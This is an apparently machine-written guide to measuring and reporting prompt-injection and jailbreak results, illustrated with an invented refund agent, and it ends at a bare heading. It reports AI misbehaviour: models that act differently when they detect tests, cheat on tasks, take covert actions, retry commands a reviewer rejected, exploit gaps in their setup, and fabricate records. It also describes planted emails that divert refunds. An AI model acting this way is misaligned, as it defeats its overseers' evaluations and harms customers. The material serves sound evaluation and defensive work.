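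Judges can also make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The observed rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge wrongly labels replies harmful more often on one system than on the other. In a published case they cite, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order with 64% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method.

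A model judge may also give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at the chip company Qualcomm, counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge rated the reply harmful in all ten evaluations. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single evaluation, across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so they attribute it to the judge's randomness.

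Some of their tests used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a rate by ten points. They also give conflicting accounts of whether a higher judge temperature raises or lowers the measured rate. Their results are a good reason to hold the judge's temperature constant and report it, but not to adjust anyone else's figures by 12 to 24 points. A temperature of zero mostly makes verdicts repeatable, but they can still be wrong.

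### Repeated and related test items

The shop's 200 runs with planted messages don't provide 200 independent pieces of evidence. One email succeeded in all five of its runs and most of the others never succeeded, so the result of an email's first run largely predicts the other four, a pattern statisticians call clustering.

The size of the problem depends on how alike the results within each cluster are. A standard measure, the intraclass correlation, is 1 when runs of the same email always agree and 0 when they are no more alike than runs of different emails. In the shop's data it is about 0.62. With *m* runs per email, dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.62 gives the equivalent number of independent runs, which is about 57 for the shop. Accounting for this widens the 95% interval around the 5.5% rate from roughly 3–10% to roughly 2–15%. The shop needs more emails rather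 than more runs of each one, because running each email 50 times instead of five would produce 2,000 runs equivalent to only about 64 independent ones.

Different emails can be related too. If an employee wrote ten versions of each of four tricks, the forty emails test only four tricks, and the shop should treat each trick as a cluster. Feng and colleagues also found that trying a variety of goals is more useful than repeating attempts at the same ones. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, their estimate of α was most stable with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals.

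How much this matters depends on whether the shop wants to know how the agent handles these 40 emails or all similar ones. NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalised accuracy*. Running the same 40 emails more times improves the shop's estimate of benchmark accuracy, but it can't remove the uncertainty about new emails that comes from testing only these 40.

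An interval for generalised accuracy is therefore wider. NIST's *New Report* points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In that case, a buyer knows which model did better on the test but can't be confident that it will do better on similar questions.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each tested system together. These models rely on more assumptions than a simple average, but they often give narrower intervals. They also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST, a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about logical arguments. Results on the same question were more consistent in the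 table set, but the table questions differed more from one another. A shop with 40 emails can learn something similar by listing the results for each email.

Related results can also help when the shop compares two agents on the same emails. In its first benchmark, the current agent wrongly paid on 12 of 200 fraudulent emails and the candidate on 5. If the candidate's five failures are all among the current agent's twelve, the agents differed on seven emails, and the candidate did better on all seven. If the agents were equally secure, chance would produce such a one-sided result only 1.6% of the time. But if the candidate failed on five different emails, the agents differed on 17, and the candidate did better on 12 and worse on 5. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so the shop needs the results for each email.

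### A table from a system card

A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model and what it found. Anthropic included tests of prompt injection in its card for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the results of a benchmark for indirect prompt injection from Gray Swan:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
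|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

These are rates for 15 attempts. For a single attempt, the rates are 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Comparing Opus 5's single-attempt rate with GPT-5.6 Sol's 15-attempt rate would make Opus 5 look 100 times as resistant instead of ten times.

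If every attack had the same chance of success and attempts were independent, the single-attempt rates would imply success rates of about 3.0% for Opus 5 and 7.2% for Opus 4.8 after 15 attempts. The reported 15-attempt rates are lower, so some attacks probably succeed repeatedly while others hardly ever do. A buyer would want to know what the successful attacks have in common.

The comparison is fairer than most because the models faced the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. It doesn't show whether the models had comparable reasoning settings and safeguards, or which model the attacks were first written for. The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is large enough to take seriously when choosing a model. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is too small to take seriously unless the benchmark is large. With 500 attack goals, it would be 10 successes against 13.

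A model's attack success rate can vary widely between tests, so a rate from one environment may not hold in another. Opus 4.8 has a single-attempt rate of 0.5% in Gray Swan's benchmark. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against the same model in a coding environment, or 2.09% with additional safeguards. For the earlier Opus 4.6, VentureBeat gives a rate of zero in a restricted coding environment but 17.8% for a single attempt when the model operated a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, that rate had risen to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

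The Opus 5 card also contains a real case in which no attacks succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair and independent sample of similar ones, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed is 2.3%. This is a strong result, but it does not justify the word "solved", especially for a browser agent that millions of people might use.

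The shop can use the card, like any developer's figures, to decide which models to try first, but it still has to measure the attack success rate for its own agent.

### What a report must state

A reader can use an attack success rate only if the report gives enough detail to show what the rate estimates and how precisely. For the shop's planted messages, the entries could look like this (invented figures):

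| What to state | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | The payment records show a refund to an account other than the customer's |
| Goals | 40 invented orders, each with a planted message based on known tricks |
| Attempts | Five per goal with the wording unchanged; mailbox restored before each |
| Attacker's access | An outside email account; no access to logs or filter scores |
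| System | Release candidate 8, with settings file; all filters and the €100 limit on |
| Rate per attempt | 11 of 200, or 5.5% |
| Rate per goal | 4 of 40, or an ASR@5 of 10% |
| Uncertainty | About 2–15% per attempt for similar emails, allowing for repeated runs |
| Judge | A script; an employee checked all 11 successes and 60 other runs and found no errors |
| Excluded runs | Three timeouts, repeated and not counted as defences |

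If the shop also runs an adaptive search, it should report that success rate separately, because an average of the two rates would not describe either kind of attacker. It should also report the maximum number of attempts and the feedback the attacking program received.

The shop should also keep the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logged data from earlier work was not detailed enough to reanalyse. With complete records, the shop can later calculate ASR@3 to compare with another test, or correct the rate if someone finds that the script missed refunds paid as vouchers.

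## What a good result does not show

Suppose that in the next round of tests on the refund agent, the benchmark records no wrongful refunds, an outside red-teamer finds nothing in five days, and the automated search ends without a successful attack. The shop's manager now wants to tell customers that the agent is secure.

A good result alone doesn't show that a deployed system is secure. That conclusion also assumes that the tests covered the attacks that matter and that the testers tried hard enough. It assumes, too, that the system they tested is the one customers will use, and that it will behave with customers as it did in the tests. Each of these assumptions has failed in practice.

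### Coverage and effort

A large number of attacks can cover only a few kinds of risk. Anthropic's early exercise with crowdworkers produced tens of thousands of attacks, but Feffer and colleagues found that some testers, who had limited time, kept returning to one area of risk because harmful output was easy to get there. Harms that are harder to provoke may have gone untested.

Tests can also use the wrong kind of interaction. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attacks, and 19 of them worked only with single messages. Good behaviour in a chat is weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat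 during training. After further safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved as an agent.

Too little effort can also make a system look secure. Most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues studied failed once somebody tuned an attack to them. To check its testers' effort, the shop could put the old fault back into the refund tool in one staged copy without telling the red-teamer. If she misses it, her clean report on the real candidate is weak evidence that the candidate is secure. Kaplan checks his measuring method in a similar way, by damaging a model by known amounts and seeing whether the method detects the damage.

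### When the tested system is not the one in use

A good result can fail to carry over to customers if the deployed system differs from the tested one by a single setting. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

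Kaplan tested only two small models and deliberately damaged them, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. But operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. If the shop tests its agent with reasoning on and then turns reasoning off, it is running an untested system.

The system can also change without the shop deciding to change it, because suppliers update models without renaming them. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The shop should use a fixed model version if its supplier offers one. Fine-tuning carries a similar risk, since Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training.

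Few changes void every result. What the shop must repeat depends on which part of the system produced the result:

| Change | What to test again | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model, or the shop fine-tunes it, edits its prompt or changes its reasoning setting | Every rate that depends on the model's behaviour, including false refusals; for a new or retrained model, also the leak judge's accuracy | Tests that bypass the model, such as direct requests to the refund tool |
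| The agent gets a new tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses | The estimated harm of every known attack, since a hijacked agent can now do more; also the benchmark, because the tool's description adds to what the model reads | Direct tests of the older tools' limits |
| The agent gets a new data source, such as email attachments | Any claim about planted instructions | Direct tests of the tools |
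| Somebody publishes a new kind of attack | Any claim that attackers have no way in | The measured rates for older attacks |

A new public attack is easy to overlook because nothing at the shop has changed. The old success rates are still correct for the old attacks, but they no longer cover what a fraudster would try.

Before blaming an update for a changed score, the shop needs to know how much scores vary without one. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023 and found large changes on several tasks. They also found that the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases when they asked again. The shop can estimate this variation roughly by running its benchmark twice on an unchanged agent.

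### When the model recognises a test

A model may act differently because it recognises a test, even if nothing else changes. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to each model, and asked questions such as whether the conversation came from an evaluation. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large developers scored higher than its predecessors. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also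 recognise tests.

These scores show what models can do when asked. During its work, a model might never consider the question, or might consider it without changing what it does. Li and colleagues therefore treat their measurement as an upper bound. The measurement also assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its users, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness in the model's reasoning, and more common when they weakened it. The researchers therefore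 could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising tests. The study doesn't show how large any such part was, or that the training failed.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that OpenAI cites. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

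The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the goal was to respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was to resist planted instructions, presumably because they distrusted a genuine warning. The matching between test and real sessions was approximate, and models that guess correctly may differ in other ways from those that don't. Still, the refund agent could fail in the same way, since it might ignore a real note from the shop about a faulty product if it suspected a prompt-injection test.

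Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it tentative. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, by Fadelli, reports a broader experiment with ten models, most of them older. They followed rules more often when told that someone might monitor them, by about 5 to 50 points on average. In both cases the experimenters told the models about the test or possible monitoring, so the results don't show that a model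 would react as strongly to its own suspicion. Kaplan cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would.

### Figures from system cards

Developers now publish figures for evaluation awareness, but those figures measure different things. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in 29% of test transcripts. Anthropic found this by analysing the model's internal activity. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed awareness only internally, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both. Someone who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of awareness.

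A model can mention tests less often without noticing fewer of them. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a system card that reports this pattern. Opus 4.6 remarked less often than its predecessor that it was being tested, but further analysis suggested that it could often still tell tests from real use. In the June 2026 system cards, however, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of test awareness significant and "not always verbalized".

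The latest figure is 43%, for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the same measure gave 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The measure counts transcripts in which a judge model links internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice. This is a stricter condition than private suspicion, so the difference between 29% and 43% does not show a trend. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also notes that developers' reports use different measures.

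In a post, cheema objects that the card gives hardly any estimate of which way the awareness pushed those choices, or how far. That seems right. The 43% figure is a reason to trust a good result less, but readers can't infer from it whether the true rate of bad behaviour is twice the measured rate or half of it. According to Kaplan, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

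### What testers can do about it

Li and colleagues want evaluators to report how recognisable a test is alongside its result. Testers also try to make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations. OpenAI warns that this can still fail, because a model may detect inconsistencies in simulated tool responses. Newer models may also recognise tests that older models did not.

Developers can do more because they have access to the model's internals. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The method worked on a model built for the purpose, and a business that rents its model cannot use it.

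The shop can compare the agent's results on two versions of its benchmark. In one, the emails contain signs that they are tests, such as round amounts and customers with implausible names. In the other, employees have edited the same emails to look like ordinary mail. If the agent wrongly pays on 1% of the obvious tests and 6% of the realistic ones (invented figures), the 1% rate is useless for predicting how often it will wrongly pay in real use. Equal rates would be mildly reassuring, though the agent may have recognised both sets as tests.

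Limits in the refund tool's own code hold whether or not the model recognises a test.

### Red-teaming for show

Some critics doubt that red-teaming deserves the trust it receives, regardless of how models perform. Feffer and colleagues made an early version of this argument in 2024, writing that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel protected without protecting them. They objected that policymakers and companies relied on a practice without settled goals, methods or standards. Specific examples of harmful behaviour had been published for only three of the six exercises they studied, and there was no agreed rule about what to disclose.

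Missing disclosure doesn't prove that the red-teaming was poor. Feffer and colleagues relied on public documents, and they accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that an outsider learns almost nothing from the statement "we red-teamed the model."

Later critics question the scope of red-teaming. Majumdar and colleagues argue that testers focus too much on models and too little on the products, people and institutions around them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that 20 of their 22 interviewees treated red-teaming as a search through possible prompts, in which success means finding many varied attacks that work. Such a search misses harms that need no attacker. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models associated speakers of African-American English with less prestigious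 jobs and judged them more harshly in criminal cases. The refund agent might likewise be more likely to believe a complaint if it is fluently written, and fraud tests would not reveal this.

Most of these interviewees were academics, and only three worked in industry, so the study is better evidence about public collections of attacks than about companies' private tests. But a company that downloads such a collection adopts its makers' idea of harm.

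### Pressure inside organisations

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release, when a serious problem is hardest to fix.

One interviewee recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. Another interviewee and his team tested a weather-forecasting system, where they got in through a back door and paused the sensors connected to the AI. The defenders could not repair the flaw, and the leadership was furious and ordered the testers to stop their attacks.

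Other pressures were less obvious. One manager told testers not to use attacks that were already online, assuming the engineers would have fixed those, so nobody checked whether they had. A domain expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would notice only the worst. Testers often lacked the standing to object. On one project six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns.

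The seventeen interviews show how an exercise can produce a clean report without anybody falsifying a result, but not how common any of this is. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience. A reader of a clean report should ask who could have stopped the testing and whether anyone did.

### Why test at all

Defenders of red-teaming can reply that it was never meant to prove that a system is secure. Majumdar and colleagues, who criticise current practice, also say that organisations gain a great deal from knowing how a system can fail, even if they don't address every risk. OpenAI says that its auditing agents, programs that use a lot of computing power to search for failures, found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user. The audits may have missed many other faults, but the ones they found were real.

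The reply is right, but it supports only exercises that lead to repairs. The shop's red-teamer showed that a stranger's email could divert a refund, which gave the developers two faults to repair. Customers will be safer after the repair, even if other faults remain. A company that files the report and changes nothing can't claim that benefit, and Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming without such follow-up a performative exercise.

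### Wording the claim

The shop's manager might write, "Independent experts have confirmed that our refund agent is secure." The tests can't support this claim, because failing to find a vulnerability doesn't show that the agent has none. The claim also omits the version and test date, so readers will apply it to whatever the shop is running a year later.

An invented example of a supported claim is "In five days of testing in November, one outside tester with access to the logs found no way to make release candidate 9 pay the wrong customer or reveal an address. She attacked a staging copy with all filters on and did not test attachments." A reader can see from this how much effort went into the test and what it didn't cover.

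The full report should add when the claim expires, for instance when the model, prompt, tools or data sources change in any way. It should state how often the agent's reasoning mentioned a test, and note that the agent may have been aware of a test without mentioning it. It should also record whether anyone restricted or stopped an attack. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for red-teaming exercises adds the testers' incentives, the reasons for withholding details, and who must make the repairs.

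A safety conclusion that relies on comparison with another model is only as good as the earlier assessment of that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports its safety conclusion partly by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. It reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. If the shop writes that candidate 9 is "no worse than" candidate 8, it should also state how candidate 8 did.

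Sometimes the test itself is faulty. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary prompted by the summer's incidents, asks whether an evaluator who discovers a misconfiguration three months later could tell a client if the client's runs were affected. The shop can check its own tests against its records of each run, and it should withdraw the claim if they show a problem. If the marketing department needs something shorter in the meantime, it can write that outside testers spent five days in November and found no way to divert a refund.

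## Fixing, retesting and deciding on release

By the end of its tests, the shop has a folder of finding records, and its developers can't work on all of them at once. They need to decide which weaknesses to fix first, where to fix them, and whether the refund agent is then fit for release. The shop's figures below are all invented.

### Triage

Someone other than the tester first tries to reproduce the finding from its record, on the version the shop intends to release. A few failed attempts prove little. The planted email that diverts a refund works in about 35% of runs, so five attempts would all fail 12% of the time, and seven are needed to bring that chance below 5%. An attack that works once in 200 attempts would need about 600 runs to meet the same standard, so the developer learns more from the log of the successful run, which records what the agent read and which tool it called, than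 from repeating the attack.

The developer then checks whether production has the same fault as the test copy, how many customers one attack could reach, and what the attacker would need to know. The shop uses this information to rank the finding and give it an owner and a date. The diverted refund involves a fault in the mail search and another in the refund tool. Each team might wait for the other, so one person, here the head of payments, is responsible for the whole finding.

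### A severity scale

The shop scores each finding on four properties:

| Property | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A nuisance, or a loss under €100 | A loss of up to €10,000 | A larger loss, or danger to a person |
| Ease | Needs inside access, rare skill or private information about the victim | Needs some skill or preparation | Anyone with an email account can do it |
| Repeatability | Works in under 1% of attempts | Works in 1–10% | Works in over 10% |
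| Reversibility | The shop can undo all of it | The shop can undo part of it | Nobody can undo it |

A finding starts at low if its harm score is 1, medium if it is 2 and high if it is 3. It moves up one level if at least two of the other properties score 3, and down one level if at least two score 1. The highest level is critical. A finding that scores 3 for both harm and reversibility never falls below high.

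| Finding (invented) | Harm | Ease | Repeatability | Reversibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email diverts another customer's refund | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | High |
| Someone posing as a customer gets her address, in 1 of 200 attempts, by citing her recent purchases | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | High |
| A customer gets the agent to write an insulting poem about the shop, in 18 of 20 attempts | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Medium |

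If the shop simply added the scores, the poem would get 9 points and the address 8. The address's low score for ease is also misleading, because a customer's violent former partner is one of the few people likely to know what she bought. The shop should record reasons like this beside the scores.

Severity then determines the deadline. If a finding is critical, the shop switches off the affected function the same day. A high-severity finding blocks the release. The shop might allow 30 days to fix a medium one and leave a low one until the next planned change.

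A "high" rating for a jailbreak may mean different things at different companies. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system.

### Where to put the fix

The shop could try to stop the diverted refund in six places:

| Place | Change | What could still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Fine-tune the model to ignore planted messages | New wording may still work | Weeks of work, possible false refusals, and a repeat of most tests |
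| Instructions | Tell the agent to disregard account details in old mail | The model may not obey | Little work, but some honest customers have changed banks |
| Filter | Block emails that look like payment notes | A fraudster can rephrase the note | Some honest emails disappear |
| Tool permissions | Let the refund tool pay only the account that paid for the order | The check may contain a coding mistake | Customers with closed accounts wait for an employee |
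| Human approval | Have an employee confirm every new account | A tired employee may approve a false one | Wages and delay |
| Removal | Stop the agent from searching old mail | Attackers may use another route | Customers have to repeat themselves |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rough idea of what training and instructions can do. OpenAI tested agents in realistic office software, with ambiguous tasks and complicated permissions that made mistakes likely. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval.

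| Model | Unauthorised transactions | Data exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 38.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no policy | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with policy | 4.3% | 4.5% |

With instructions, the older model made nearly as few unauthorised payments as the newer, more cautiously trained model did without them. This is only a loose comparison of instructions with training, because the models also differ in other ways. The policy didn't reduce data exfiltration by Astra at all, and even the best combination left unauthorised transactions at 4.3% in these deliberately difficult tests.

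Limiting what a system can do is often more reliable than teaching it to refuse. Even if training and instructions cut the success rate of the planted email from 35% to 1%, a fraudster could keep sending messages until one worked. A tool that compares two account numbers gives the same answer however the email is worded. Its code may contain an ordinary bug, but developers can find it and fix it once.

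The same approach works for the address. If the order lookup no longer returns addresses, the agent can't reveal them, and customers who want to check theirs can log in to the website. It doesn't work for the poem, because the agent needs to write text, so the shop has to rely on instructions and perhaps a filter. Developers of general models have a more serious version of this problem, since dangerous help is also often just text. One remedy is to restrict who can use the model.

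An approval step limits an agent only if the tool can't act without approval. OpenAI tested how models react when Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands in OpenAI's coding product, rejects an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again, while Astra never tried. In 0.3% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited gaps in the setup, which OpenAI had configured poorly on purpose.

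Safeguards also make a product less useful or more expensive. In OpenAI's biology tests, the score for safe answers to the most serious requests rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 for Astra, while false refusals of harmless requests doubled from about 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI also now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions as it works. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that this monitoring increases computing use by 20%. It will also sometimes interrupt legitimate work. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops. A shop that builds its agent on such a model therefore has to plan for tasks, such as refunds, that stop halfway.

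### Retesting

Suppose the developers choose the filter because it is quickest to build. They rerun the 50 attacks that the red-teamer and the automated search recorded, and all of them fail. The red-teamer then writes 50 new variants without seeing the filter's rules, and 8 of them (16%) succeed, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 29%. The developers have mostly fitted the filter to the old emails. If it worked equally well on both sets, all eight successes would fall among the new variants by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

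The shop also needs to run both sets on the unrepaired agent, and to check how each repair affects honest customers:

| Version | Recorded attacks that succeed | Fresh variants that succeed | Honest requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 31 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 2 of 100 |
| Filter | 0 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 9 of 100 |
| Account check in the refund tool | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 100, and 4 more go to an employee |

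Nineteen of the recorded attacks failed when rerun without any repair. Attacks were recorded only if they had worked at least once, but many work only some of the time. A developer who reran them once after an ineffective repair could therefore believe it had stopped 19 attacks. The filter did help, cutting successes among fresh variants from 21 to 8, but it also turned away 7 more of every 100 honest customers.

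After moving the fix into the refund tool, the shop also tests it by sending requests directly to the tool. It should then give the red-teamer a day to attack knowing exactly how the new check works, because attack variants written without that knowledge may all miss the same gap.

OpenAI uses a similar precaution. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of training. Other held-out attackers adapted to the model's replies over several messages. However, OpenAI generated the fixed prompts by attacking its earlier models. Prompts chosen because they beat an old model make the new one look better by comparison, even if the new one has different weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores are expected for this reason.

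### The regression suite

Once a repair works, the team adds the attack to the regression suite, along with its starting state, the correct result and the number of times to run it. The planted email attack needs at least seven runs, for the reason given under triage. Running the address attack 600 times after every edit is impractical, so the suite should instead check that the order lookup returns no address, which takes one run.

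The suite catches faults that return, for example when a developer rewrites the refund tool and forgets the account check. Models can also get worse between versions. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had regressed in GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, and adjusted the model's refusals for high-risk requests.

But like any fixed test, a suite becomes weaker evidence of security as developers adjust the system to it and fraudsters move on to other attacks. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests from Astra's system card because recent models had saturated them. The company still checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier periods and adds new rounds of attacks by its latest automated red-teamers.

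### Release criteria and possible outcomes

The shop wrote its release criteria before testing. They might be:

| Subject | Required result |
|---|---|
| Refunds to the wrong account | None in 300 fresh attacks, and the refund tool rejects every direct request for one |
| Disclosure of customers' details | None in 1,000 attempts, and the order lookup returns no address |
| Honest requests | The agent wrongly refuses at most 3% |
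| Open findings | None rated high or critical |
| Unfinished tests | Count as failures |

The filter would have failed the 3% limit even if it had stopped every attack. The shop can change a criterion that turns out to be unreasonable, but it should record the old version, the reason and who agreed, so that people can later check whether the change was justified.

A candidate that meets every criterion can go into use. If it fails on one function, a *restricted release* can leave that function out, so the agent answers questions while employees still pay the refunds. In a *staged release*, the agent might begin with 5% of the mail and get more if the results stay good. This helps only if somebody watches the results and can switch back. Delay makes sense when the shop knows what to repair and roughly how long it will take. If no repair would leave a product worth having, the shop should not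 release the agent.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk remains after any repair, and a named person has to accept or decline it in writing. That person should have the authority to stop the release and be accountable for the losses. The red-teamer can describe the risk but has no authority to accept it for the shop, and the project manager is under pressure to meet a launch date. Ren and colleagues cite research by Ali and colleagues that identifies pressure to launch products as one of the main obstacles to ethics work in companies.

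An entry might read: "An employee can still approve a false claim above €100. The finance director accepts this until 1 March, because the daily cap limits the loss to €2,000." The shop must then review the decision by that date. The finance director can more easily accept a loss of the shop's own money than a danger to a customer who knows nothing about it, so the shop should remove the risk of revealing an address rather than accept it, even if that is less convenient.

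### From test scores to risk estimates

The finance director can't tell from an attack success rate how much money the shop will lose. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to make such estimates for the most capable models. They calculate risk by multiplying how often somebody starts an attack, the probability that the whole attack works, and the harm it does.

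One method of estimating AI risk starts with specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Analysts break each scenario into measurable parts and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how a given score would change each part, with a most likely value and a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a distribution of possible harm. Decision-makers could then compare a claim such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year" with a limit set in advance.

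The refund agent needs only a simple version. If fraudsters send 50 emails a month, 2.5% succeed and each success costs €80, the shop loses €100 a month. But the shop has only guessed the number of emails. If the true number is between 10 and 1,000, the monthly loss is between €20 and €2,000. Measuring the 2.5% more precisely would barely narrow that range, while counting fraud attempts would narrow it a great deal. Murray and colleagues also argue that risk models can show where further testing would help most.

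The weak point is the link from scores to harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that little data exists on harm AI has caused, so the estimates are hard to check. They rely on experts, and because few people know both AI and the risk in question, they also explore using language models as estimators. The simulation carries each expert's uncertainty through to the result, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share. Murray and colleagues compare their approach with aviation, where US rules require the most serious failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation engineers have long records of component failures, and nobody has comparable records for AI. A risk estimate is still useful for finding out why two people disagree about a release, as long as nobody treats it as a measurement.

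### GPT-6 Astra: a restricted release

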